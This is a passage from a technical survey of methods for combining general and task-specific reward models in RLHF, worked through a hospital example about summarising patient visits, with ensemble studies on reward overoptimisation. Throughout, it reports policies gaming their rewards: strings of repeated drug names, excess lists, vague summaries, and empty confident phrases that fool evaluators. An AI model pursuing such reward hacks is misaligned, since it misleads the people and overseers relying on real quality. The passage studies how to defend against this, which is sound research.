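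If only the mean were subtracted from each model's scores, the model with the more widely spread scores would dominate the total. If task-specific scores have a standard deviation of 3 and general scores a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the task-specific model accounts for 90% of the variance of their sum. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identified this bias in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper corrects the bias by rescaling each reward by its variance.

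The result also depends on whether the rewards are standardised before or after they are added. GRPO normally adds them first and standardises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, in which the first response fails both tests. GRPO gives the responses training signals of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second passes one test or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between their totals. Standardising each reward before adding them gives ±0.71 when the second response passes one test and ±1.41 when it passes both.

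Standardisation magnifies trivial differences, so scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 come out the same as scores of 0, 3 and 6. It also sets zero at the group's mean, so a garbled summary scores higher when the policy's other summaries are garbled too. A fixed baseline avoids the second problem. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, drew 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy, then trained two further models to predict the mean and standard deviation of their scores for any prompt. In iterated RLHF, a developer would have to repeat this whenever a reward model was retrained, since retraining can change both the constant added to its scores and their spread.

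### Averages, minima and penalties for disagreement

Suppose that the hospital's policy has written three summaries of the same visit, with these standardised scores:

| Summary | General score | Task-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| A: complete and readable | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B: a string of repeated drug names | −1.5 | 2.8 |
| C: fluent, but leaves out a changed dose | 2.6 | −0.6 |

B exploits the task-specific model and C exploits the general one. The hospital would want A.

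The simplest rule is a weighted mean,

(1 − w) · r_general + w · r_task,

where w is the weight on the task-specific score. It uses all the information in both scores, and errors that are independent partly cancel. But as Coste and colleagues note, it is not a cautious rule, because one large overestimate can outweigh an accurate low score. With equal weights, the mean picks C. Adjusting the weights barely helps: C wins whenever w is below 0.545, and B wins whenever it is above 0.548. A wins only in the sliver between, which a developer could hardly find without already knowing the right answer.

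Averaging also works less well when one model is worse than the other. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) averaged a model trained on preference pairs with a weaker one trained on ratings of separate qualities, and got worse best-of-n results than with the first model alone. They replaced the two models with one network that has two output layers, one for each kind of data. A developer could use the same design to get a general and a task-specific score while running only one model, though the two scores might then be more likely to share errors.

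*Worst-case optimisation* uses the lower score:

min(r_general, r_task).

A response then earns a high reward only if both scores are high. Coste and colleagues explain that the policy gains nothing by exploiting one model as long as another model does not overrate the response. The rule also has no setting to tune. It picks A, whose lower score is 0.8, over C (−0.6) and B (−1.5).

A drawback of using the lower score is that the higher one has no effect on training. If the task-specific score of A rose from 0.9 to 3, its reward would still be its general score of 0.8. This can cause problems in tasks where good work looks odd to outsiders. For example, doctors may want terse notes, while the general model's public training data may favour friendly, full sentences. The general score would then usually be the lower one, and the policy could raise its reward only by becoming chattier. The lowest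 score in an ensemble is a cautious estimate because all members estimate the same thing, but general and task-specific models estimate different things, so the lower score may reflect a different standard rather than caution.

*Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* keeps the mean but subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

mean − λ · variance.

For two models, the variance is the square of half the gap between their scores. Coste and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.5. At that value, the 4.3-point gap between B's scores lowers its reward by 2.3 points, from 0.65 to −1.66. A's reward barely changes, so it is now higher than B's.

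Under this rule, with two models, once one score leads the other by more than 1/λ, raising it further lowers the reward, because the penalty grows faster than the mean. At λ = 0.5, this happens when the lead exceeds two points. This stops the policy from adding ever more drug names, but it would also stop it from improving in a way that only doctors value. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty.

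Eisenstein and colleagues also tried other rules on ensembles of five models, including the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. With only two models, these two rules are equivalent to the mean and worst-case optimisation, respectively. The median of two scores is their mean. Their standard deviation is half the gap between them, so subtracting it from the mean gives the lower score.

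### Asking for responses that are good on both counts

Wang and colleagues, who devised the fixed baseline, also derived a rule from a definition of success. They treat "good" as a yes-or-no property and want the policy to write as the reference policy would if it produced only good responses. By Bayes' rule, that policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y).

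Training with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1 leads to a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(reward). If the reward is log P(good | x, y), this policy is the reference policy conditioned on the response being good.

That leaves the probability itself. Wang and colleagues count a response as good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response for the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of this as σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the reference response's score. Subtracting r_ref(x) also removes the unknown constant C(x). With two reward models, they assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on one count is independent of the judgement on the other. The probability of being good on both is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

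log σ(r_general − ref_general) + log σ(r_task − ref_task).

Each term rises almost point for point with its score while the score is well below its reference, then flattens above it. If people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores multiplies the second's probability relative to the first by about ten, although few people could tell the two apart. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. Flattening therefore removes most of the gain from raising an already high score, and reward models are least reliable at high scores.

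The transformation also limits how far a high score on one model can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both scores, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 0.81/0.45, or 1.8. In the hospital example, with both references at zero, A has the higher transformed sum. The standardised scores in that example are no longer in Bradley-Terry units, so the sums are not true log-probabilities, but the curve has the same effect.

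The references replace weights. Lowering the reference for one score makes its term flatten sooner, so training concentrates on the other score. When training for helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting policy's response scores. When combining helpfulness with harmlessness, they used the median for both in best-of-n sampling and the 75th percentile for helpfulness in reinforcement learning. Using the same reference for every prompt did worse than not transforming the scores, because raw scores have no common zero across prompts.

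Their experiments favoured the transformed sum over the best weighted sum of raw scores, but they combined rewards for two different aims, not rewards from two sources of data about the same task. The formula's weak point is that it assumes the reward models' errors are independent. If both models tend to overrate confident prose, the formula still multiplies their probabilities as though each were separate evidence.

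### Setting a floor for one score

The two scores need not have equal standing. The hospital may want the best summary by its doctors' standard, provided that the text remains acceptable by the general one. It can write this as a constrained problem:

maximise E[r_task] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[r_general] ≥ θ,

where θ is the floor. The usual method introduces a weight μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the policy on r_task + μ · r_general. After each batch, it updates the weight:

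μ ← max(0, μ + η · (θ − average general score)),

where η is now the size of the step. The weight grows while the general score is below the floor and shrinks once it is above. A constrained method is thus a weighted sum whose weight adjusts during training, so the developer chooses a level of acceptable quality instead of a rate of exchange between two scores.

For any fixed weight μ on the general reward, the ideal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^((r_task + μ · r_general)/β). *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses this formula to estimate μ from existing data. In one experiment, a policy chose between two candidate responses to each prompt, with safety as the main reward and a required minimum of −0.647 for average helpfulness. The fitted weight raised average helpfulness from −0.887 to −0.648, almost exactly the minimum.

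Choosing the floor's level is difficult. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set it by looking for the *proxy point*, the value of a reward beyond which increases come with worse results on a gold standard. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking or informing. The gold standard was an average of other text measures. They first trained policies on each reward alone to see where the gold-standard score began to fall. But the rewards are correlated, so raising one changes how far the other can rise before that score falls. The best pair of values therefore differed from the two separate proxy points, and they fitted a surface to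 the results to find it.

Moskovitz and colleagues tried proxy points as floors, as caps and as exact targets. With an exact target, the weight on a score can become negative, so that training lowers the score when it has overshot. For the hospital, this suggests setting both a minimum and a maximum for the general score, since C's score of 2.6 is itself a warning sign. The method needs enough gold measurements to locate the proxy points, and thresholds 10% too high or too low gave worse results. It also needs a weight that responds quickly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a learned reward model. The smooth function that bounded the weight kept it high for too long after the policy had met the constraint, so the researchers clipped the weight to between −1 and 1 instead.

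A floor of zero on the general score constrains the average across the hospital's summaries. If every response had to meet the floor, B would be ruled out and A would be the best choice, since it has a higher task-specific score than C. With a floor on the average, the policy can mix A and B. If the KL penalty is negligible, a policy that writes A 65% of the time and B 35% of the time has an average general score of about zero, which meets the floor. Its average task-specific score is 1.56, compared with 0.9 for always writing A. The constraint would therefore permit about a third of the summaries to be strings of drug names.

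One way to protect each response is to count the task-specific reward only when the general score passes a threshold. *GDPO* uses such a gate between other rewards. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward was much easier to raise than another, the policy often optimised the easier one even if the other had a larger weight. Withholding the easier reward until the harder one passed its threshold worked better. Their gate gives a failing response zero, which works when passing responses never score below zero. With standardised scores, B would get 0 and rank above C, which has −0.6, so the hospital would have to give failing summaries a clearly low reward.

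Safety researchers have developed other alternatives in which harmfulness is the constrained score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the policy's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off during text generation, which would let a developer change the floor without retraining.

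The standard guarantees for Lagrange multipliers cover the average of the policies produced during training, but developers deploy the last one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that nobody can average the parameters of a large model in this way. It instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds its limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers but changes the updates so that the final policy converges too. Its formulation can also combine rewards that have fixed weights with rewards that have floors.

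### Choosing a model for each prompt

A developer can also avoid combining scores by using whichever reward model suits the prompt. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this choice to an agent, a language model that can search the web and run code. The agent starts with a library of one general reward model. For each prompt, it either selects a reward from the library or adds a new one. It can download a specialised reward model from the public repository Hugging Face or write a program that checks the answer, for example by running code against test cases. A separate step tests each addition before it enters the library.

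To test the selection step alone, Feng and colleagues took 50 leading reward models and 400 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each question has one good response and three bad ones. They converted each reward model's scores for the four responses into probabilities, and the model passed a question if the good response's probability was above one half.

| Method | Questions passed |
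|---|---|
| Model picked at random | 78.4% |
| Best single model | 87.2% |
| Average of the top 2 models | 87.4% |
| Average of the top 10 models | 77.9% |
| Average of all 50 models | 51.5% |
| Model selected by the agent (GPT-5.1) | 90.4% |
| At least one of the 50 passes | 93.5% |

The agent came close to the ceiling, while averaging many models was worse than using the best one. Some of that loss may come from differences in scale, since the models with the widest spread dominated the averages if these used raw scores. The test also requires the good response to score clearly higher, and averaging models that disagree shrinks that margin. The results are therefore stronger evidence against careless averaging than against averaging in general.

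A serious drawback of selecting between a general and a task-specific model is that nothing checks the selected model's errors. A sensible agent would send every visit summary to the doctors' model, which would pick B, while the general model would pick C. Letting the agent change models between responses to the same prompt might catch B, but the scores would then need a common scale again. The agent also relies on published descriptions of reward models, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge can be outdated or misleading. Selection suits a policy that does many unrelated jobs better than one that needs a second check on the same job.

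### Learning the weights from a few gold scores

If a developer can obtain some gold scores, they can show how much weight each model deserves. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do this when the model is answering, without training the policy. Their method, the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), draws n responses from a reference language model and gives each the score

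ω_1 · r_general + ω_2 · r_task + (ω_0 − 1) · log π_ref(y|x),

here written for two reward models. The weights ω can be any numbers. The last term controls how closely the choice follows the reference model. It disappears at ω_0 = 1, because the responses already come from that model in the right proportions. SLOP then either takes the response with the highest score or picks one at random, with a probability proportional to e^score.

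To set the weights, the researchers obtained gold scores for the candidate responses to 200 prompts, then adjusted the weights step by step to raise the average gold score of the chosen responses. An optional penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit. Their tests used school mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, where the gold scores come from an answer key and nobody has to rate the responses. The mathematics test combined the probabilities that four language models gave to each answer, not the scores of separate reward models. For the hospital, doctors would have to rate 4,000 summaries, 20 for each of 200 visits.

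The calibrated weights can be negative. In the science test, the researchers simulated a reward model and varied its accuracy. Its weight became negative when its accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, because a score that is usually wrong is still informative.

Even a useful reward model can get a negative weight. In a simplified case with two possible answers and normally distributed scores, the researchers show that the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Here μ lists the average margin by which each model scores the right answer above the wrong one, and Σ is the covariance matrix of those margins. If two models' margins have equal variance and correlation ρ, the general model's weight is proportional to μ_general − ρ · μ_task. If the general model's average margin is half the task-specific model's and ρ is 0.7, its weight is negative, because subtracting its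 score cancels some of the error the two models share.

A negative weight on the general score would be right for the calibration responses but dangerous in training, because the policy would earn reward for the garbled text that the general model was meant to prevent. A hospital that wants the general model as a safeguard should keep that model's weight at zero or above and recalibrate each round on responses from the latest policy.

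### Combining gradients instead of scores

Another approach keeps the rewards separate until the moment of updating the policy. Let g_a and g_b be the changes to the policy's weights that would raise rewards a and b fastest. As in the training of reward models on mixed domains, the two can conflict, which makes g_a · g_b negative. Gradient surgery then replaces g_a with

g_a − (g_a · g_b / |g_b|²) · g_b,

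which removes the part that works against b. It treats g_b in the same way and adds the two results. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, do this separately for each module of the network, so that a conflict in one layer does not restrict the updates in others. In their training on mathematics and chat, this beat simple mixing by 4.5 points on average with one language model and 4.3 with another, but it beat surgery on the whole network by less than one point. Each of their prompts had only one reward, either an answer check or a general reward model's score, so the experiments do not cover two scores for the same response. Surgery also assumes that both gradients are worth following. With B, it would remove only the part of the push towards repeated drug names that lowers the general score, and leave the rest.

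### A response that both models overrate

Suppose the policy writes a fourth summary, D, with a general score of 1.8 and a task-specific score of 1.7. It is fluent and covers everything doctors usually look for, but one dose is wrong. Neither model was trained to compare doses with the patient's record. The table shows the reward for each summary, with λ = 0.5 for the disagreement penalty and the references and floor set to zero.

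| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice before D | Choice with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.75 | C | D |
| Worst case | 0.80 | −1.50 | −0.60 | 1.70 | A | D |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 0.85 | −1.66 | −0.28 | 1.75 | A | D |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −0.71 | −1.76 | −1.11 | −0.32 | A | D |
| Task-specific score, with a floor on each general score | 0.90 | below floor | −0.60 | 1.70 | A | D |
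| General model alone | 0.80 | −1.50 | 2.60 | 1.80 | C | C |
| Task-specific model alone | 0.90 | 2.80 | −0.60 | 1.70 | B | B |

Every rule that uses both scores now picks D. Both of D's scores are higher than A's, and they differ by 0.1, as A's do. Any rule that favours high scores and small gaps therefore ranks D above A, however cautious the rule is. Using only one model's score avoids D, but selects B or C instead.

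Changing the weights would not help either. No weighted sum ranks A first, even with negative weights, because A lies inside the triangle that B, C and D form on a plot of the two scores. The hospital needs information that neither score contains, such as a doctor's check of the summary or the result of a program that compares every dose with the record.

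## Do ensembles of reward models prevent overoptimisation?

Experiments with ensembles provide the best evidence on how much it matters when every reward model overrates the same response. In nearly all the experiments below, the members of an ensemble learned from the same preference data, and researchers optimised the policy for a single round. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about iterated RLHF and about pairing general and task-specific reward models, which learn from different data.

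Ensembles usually reduce overoptimisation, and in the first major study they seemed to stop it almost completely. In later experiments, all the members of an ensemble sometimes rewarded the same flaws, and one larger reward model sometimes did as well as several smaller ones.

### Five reward models that differ only in their seeds

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test with language models in 2023. They borrowed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion, and proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion.

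Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on identical labels for 46,000 prompts. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

For best-of-n sampling, they drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it, compared with the average result of using one member alone. These percentages depend on where the gold reward scale sets zero, so the shape of the curves is more informative. The gold reward never began to fall under worst-case or uncertainty-weighted optimisation, but it did under mean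 optimisation when the labels were noisy.

Training against the mean probably let the policy exploit individual members' overestimates, which would help to explain why the mean failed. In the PPO runs with noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained against their mean, but only by about 20% under uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-n sampling. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without any notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then ended with a clearly lower gold reward.

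Ensembles of three reward models did noticeably worse than ensembles of four, but adding a fifth model helped little. Ensembling added to the gains from larger reward models and more data, and it still helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles help as much in iterated RLHF, where developers retrain the reward models on fresh feedback.

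### Models from different pretraining runs

Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds start from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues investigated whether this makes them too similar. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each run used different starting weights and a different sample of text from the same collection. They fine-tuned each network five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

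Two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in conversation, used human preferences. The conversation data came from Bai and colleagues. The third task was writing news summaries that agree with their source, and its reward models were trained on labels for whether one text follows from another rather than on preferences.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The models' scores differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. Picking the best of 64 summaries raised the average score by 2.21 points when scored by the model that picked them, by 1.96 when scored by other models from the same pretraining run, and by 1.68 when scored by models from other runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore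 disappeared when models from other runs did the scoring, and checking only with models from the same run would have missed more than half of that excess.

Bai and colleagues checked one reward model with another. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both models had the same pretraining, so this test may have understated reward hacking.

Pretraining matters because many different scoring rules rank the preference pairs in the training data about equally well and diverge only on unfamiliar responses. The rule a reward model learns depends partly on the features its pretrained network already represents, so models built from the same network tend to extrapolate in the same way. An ensemble can cancel more errors when its models come from different pretrained networks, because their errors are more varied.

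The table shows results for Reddit summaries when the mean score of five reward models is used to choose the best of 64 candidates. A larger T5 reward model measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Ensemble with shared pretraining | Ensemble with separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
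| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining made the benefit of an ensemble roughly twice as large or more, and the benefit did not disappear as the models grew. But model size mattered at least as much. Five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters, 3.85 billion in all, won 85.0% of comparisons, while a single model of 3 billion won 85.3%. On the helpfulness task, the ensemble did slightly better, with 79.2% to the single model's 77.9%. A developer with a fixed amount of memory would therefore have gained little by choosing an ensemble over one larger model.

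Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further than best-of-n sampling and produced clear overoptimisation. The next table gives the larger T5 model's average score for helpfulness when the reward was the mean of five 220-million-parameter models. A smaller KL penalty lets the policy move further.

| KL penalty | Single model | Ensemble with shared pretraining | Ensemble with separate pretraining |
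|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

All three rewards eventually failed. The ensemble with separate pretraining had the highest peak score and the smallest fall, which left the developer more room for error in setting the penalty. When its members had 770 million or 3 billion parameters, the score kept rising over the whole range of penalties tested.

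That last result may be too favourable, because the model used to evaluate the policies was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also compared the responses using PaLM 2, a large Google language model that had not been trained on those preferences. In this comparison, ensembles still did better than single models, but more reward hacking was apparent, with win rates falling as KL grew.

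These results are somewhat encouraging for pairing a general reward model with a task-specific one. The hospital could download a general reward model built on one pretrained network and train its own on another, so the two would have separate pretraining at almost no extra cost. It is unknown whether separate pretraining helps as much with two models as with five.

### Flaws that every member rewarded

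Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the outputs of policies trained against 770-million-parameter reward models. They found that training changed the outputs in five ways that even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did not prevent.

In the helpfulness task, the policy came to write about half of its replies as lists. Only about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected responses, so the labels did not obviously favour lists. Yet three of the five reward models in the ensemble, when used alone, also led to policies that wrote many of their replies as lists.

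Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they copied from the post. Here, people had shown a slight preference in the data for longer summaries and more copying. Training exaggerated this preference, producing summaries far longer than typical ones in the data.

In the news task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A vague summary makes few claims, so it rarely contradicts its source. Every ensemble member rewarded vague summaries, and ensembles gave only small gains. Pretraining the members separately made little difference, presumably because vagueness is such a simple strategy that any reward model for factual agreement would reward it.

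Eisenstein and colleagues explain these failures by citing earlier work showing that disagreement among an ensemble's members indicates uncertainty well for borderline cases but tends to be too low for examples far from the training data. Optimisation pushes the policy towards such examples. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved that adding members to an average removes their independent errors but not any bias they share.

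### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can practically eliminate overoptimisation, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they only mitigate it. The quality of the ensembles cannot explain this disagreement, because the members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles all had the same pretraining, which makes those ensembles the weaker kind by Eisenstein and colleagues' standard.

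The source of the labels is a more likely reason. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the data and to score the policies. If it had overrated lists, a policy that wrote only lists would have received a high gold reward and been counted as a success. The label noise was also random, so it had no pattern for a policy to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, which can contain consistent biases, and looked for changes in the text that no reward score would reveal.

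The two studies also measured the relation between reward and KL differently. Coste and colleagues recorded both at successive points in one PPO run of 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL penalty until it had roughly converged, which meant 20,000 steps on the two preference tasks. They argue that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its current KL. A curve from one run can therefore miss forms of exploitation that take longer to appear.

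The studies' findings differ even on how to combine the scores. Coste and colleagues found that taking the mean was the least safe rule, but in the later study it was usually the best rule or close to it. Cautious rules did slightly better only for Reddit summaries with the smaller reward models.

Differences in noise and in the amount of optimisation could explain this. Each member of Coste and colleagues' main ensemble had only 44 million parameters, and the mean failed when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. They also selected from as many as 12,500 responses, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64, or about 3.2 nats. Caution probably matters more when the members are less reliable and the optimisation is stronger. Both conditions would apply to a hospital that has only a few thousand comparisons and plans many rounds of training.

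### Ensembles that share most of their parameters

In 2024, two groups tried to reduce the memory that an ensemble needs by having its members share most of their network.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, built ensembles of three members from Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Three separate reward models have 3(M + L) parameters, where M is the number in the main network and L the number in an output layer. Their smallest design shares one main network among three output layers, which reduces the total to M + 3L. The other design also gives each member a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that modifies the main network without changing its original weights. If each adapter has A parameters, the total is M + 3L + 3A, still not much more than one model. Adapters alone did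 not work well, so the researchers first trained the main network on one set of preferences and then the adapters on another.

GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with those of an older model. All the ensembles gave higher win rates than a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 200, the LoRA design did as well as three separate models. It did best in PPO, where three separate models needed too much memory to test. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the LoRA design scored 4.35 and the design with shared layers 4.20, a gap of about one standard error. Averaging the ensemble's rewards gave similar results to a more cautious rule, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

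The ensembles produced better responses in the experiment, but it provides less evidence about overoptimisation because it did not track the proxy and gold rewards together over a long run. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They used one main network with three output layers and took the lowest of the three scores. The policy and proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion.

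With a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. Using three output layers on a shared network avoided most of that fall and achieved a gold reward similar to using three separate models. It also took one pass through the training data, compared with three for the separate models.

The three separate models in this comparison probably also had little diversity, since they all started from the same language model, so the result does not necessarily contradict the finding that members need different pretraining to be useful. It suggests that keeping full copies of the network adds little when members have the same pretraining. It does not suggest that a shared network can replace separate pretraining, and neither design addresses bias in the preferences themselves.

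### Weaker results in 2026

Recent studies mostly include ensembles as baselines for newer methods. Their results are less encouraging than those from 2023, but they also test ensembles under less favourable conditions.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared a single reward model with an uncertainty-weighted ensemble of three. They used smaller models in the ensemble so that its total size was similar to the single model's. The table shows how often the trained policy's response beat a human-written one. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to judge responses for the two smaller policy sizes and GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger ones. The instructions come from the AlpacaFarm dataset. Pythia and Qwen2.5 are families of open language models.

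| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

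On summaries, the ensemble did worse than the single reward model every time. On instructions, training against the single model made the policy worse, while training against the ensemble left it about as good as it was before training.

The last four ensemble results come from one run each, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Splitting a fixed number of parameters three ways also weakens every member, and Coste and colleagues had already found that three members were too few. However, the members' size does not fully explain the problem, because larger reward models in the ensemble did not improve the results with the smallest Pythia policy.

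Ono and colleagues' own method estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. GRPO reinforces responses that score above their group's average, so the method calculates how much the reward model's output weights would have to change to move each response across that average. If a tiny change would be enough, the method reduces the response's influence on training or even reverses it. The method won the most comparisons in five of the six settings. On the smallest Pythia policy, its win rate was 60.0%, against 21.0% for ordinary training. It still needed a KL penalty, since gold reward collapsed when the penalty was very small.

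Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tested whether ensembles rank held-out responses more accurately than single reward models. They trained reward models based on two 2-billion-parameter Gemma language models, using 40,000 or 400,000 preference pairs, and tested each on four datasets. The ensemble was more accurate than a single model in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The difference in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 3.4.

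The effect of shared errors is particularly clear on RewardBench's difficult chat questions. The single model based on the older Gemma and trained on 40,000 pairs was right only 37.3% of the time, so it usually preferred the worse answer. The ensemble was right 38.2% of the time. If the members had been making independent mistakes around the level of guessing, neither figure should have been so far below 50%. The members had evidently learned the same misleading cue, and combining them did not correct for it.

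Duan and colleagues tried to remove such cues from a single model by making its score depend on only a few features. On test pairs whose worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. On the difficult chat questions, accuracy rose to 43.3%, higher than the ensemble's but still below chance.

None of these tests establishes how ensembles behave at the scale of today's leading models. In the ensemble experiments described here, the largest policy whose size is public had about 7 billion parameters.

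### Evaluators from four model families

If shared pretraining and shared preference data cause shared errors, an ensemble of models from different developers might avoid them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tests a similar idea. Its method, RLME, uses an ordinary language model as the evaluator instead of a trained reward model. The evaluator receives a question and the policy's answer, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that it would reply "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. Unlike the other experiments, this one used an ensemble in which no member was trained on preferences for the task.

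The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key. When the policy served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as with rewards based on the answer key. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to declare that its conclusion was the only logical one. The researchers compare the evaluator's weakness to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content.

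They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, all from different developers. The reward became smoother, but the same late collapse followed. The policy found empty phrases that most of the evaluators accepted, even though the solutions were wrong.

This negative result is stronger than it may seem, because averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give an answer a 100% probability of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it about 32%. A single very low probability therefore reduces the reward sharply. The collapse occurred anyway, which suggests that such low probabilities had become rare. Different developers' models can evidently share a tendency to overrate confident prose. The evaluators were also all estimating whether an answer was correct,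 whereas a general and a task-specific reward model would judge a response by different standards.

A small amount of reliable information helped more than the three extra evaluators. In another experiment, the policy again evaluated itself, but the evaluator's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the problems. Accuracy then stayed stable during long training. When only 1% of the prompts included the correct answer, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse. The hospital has no answer key, so the nearest equivalent would be having doctors check a small share of its summaries.

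## When do two reward models agree and err, or disagree and both have a point?

Averaging reward models cannot remove a mistake that all of them make, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with lists and vague summaries. Recent theory quantifies this limit, mostly for ensembles whose members all estimate the same quality about equally well. A general and a task-specific reward model fit that description poorly, because one is usually more accurate on the task and the two may reward different things. The theory is indirect evidence about such pairs, and it does not cover repeated rounds of training.

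### Splitting a score into quality, offset and error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J reward models that score responses on a common scale. They write model j's score for response y to prompt x as

r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + ε_j(x, y).

Here q is the response's true quality. The offset b_j is the average amount by which model j overrates or underrates responses to this prompt. The error ε_j is whatever remains, and it averages zero over the responses the policy might generate.

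The offset does not affect which response has the highest average score. A model that scores every summary of a complicated visit two points too low still ranks those summaries correctly. The error matters because it differs between responses to the same prompt. For example, a model that overrates repeated drug names has a large positive error on summaries that contain them.

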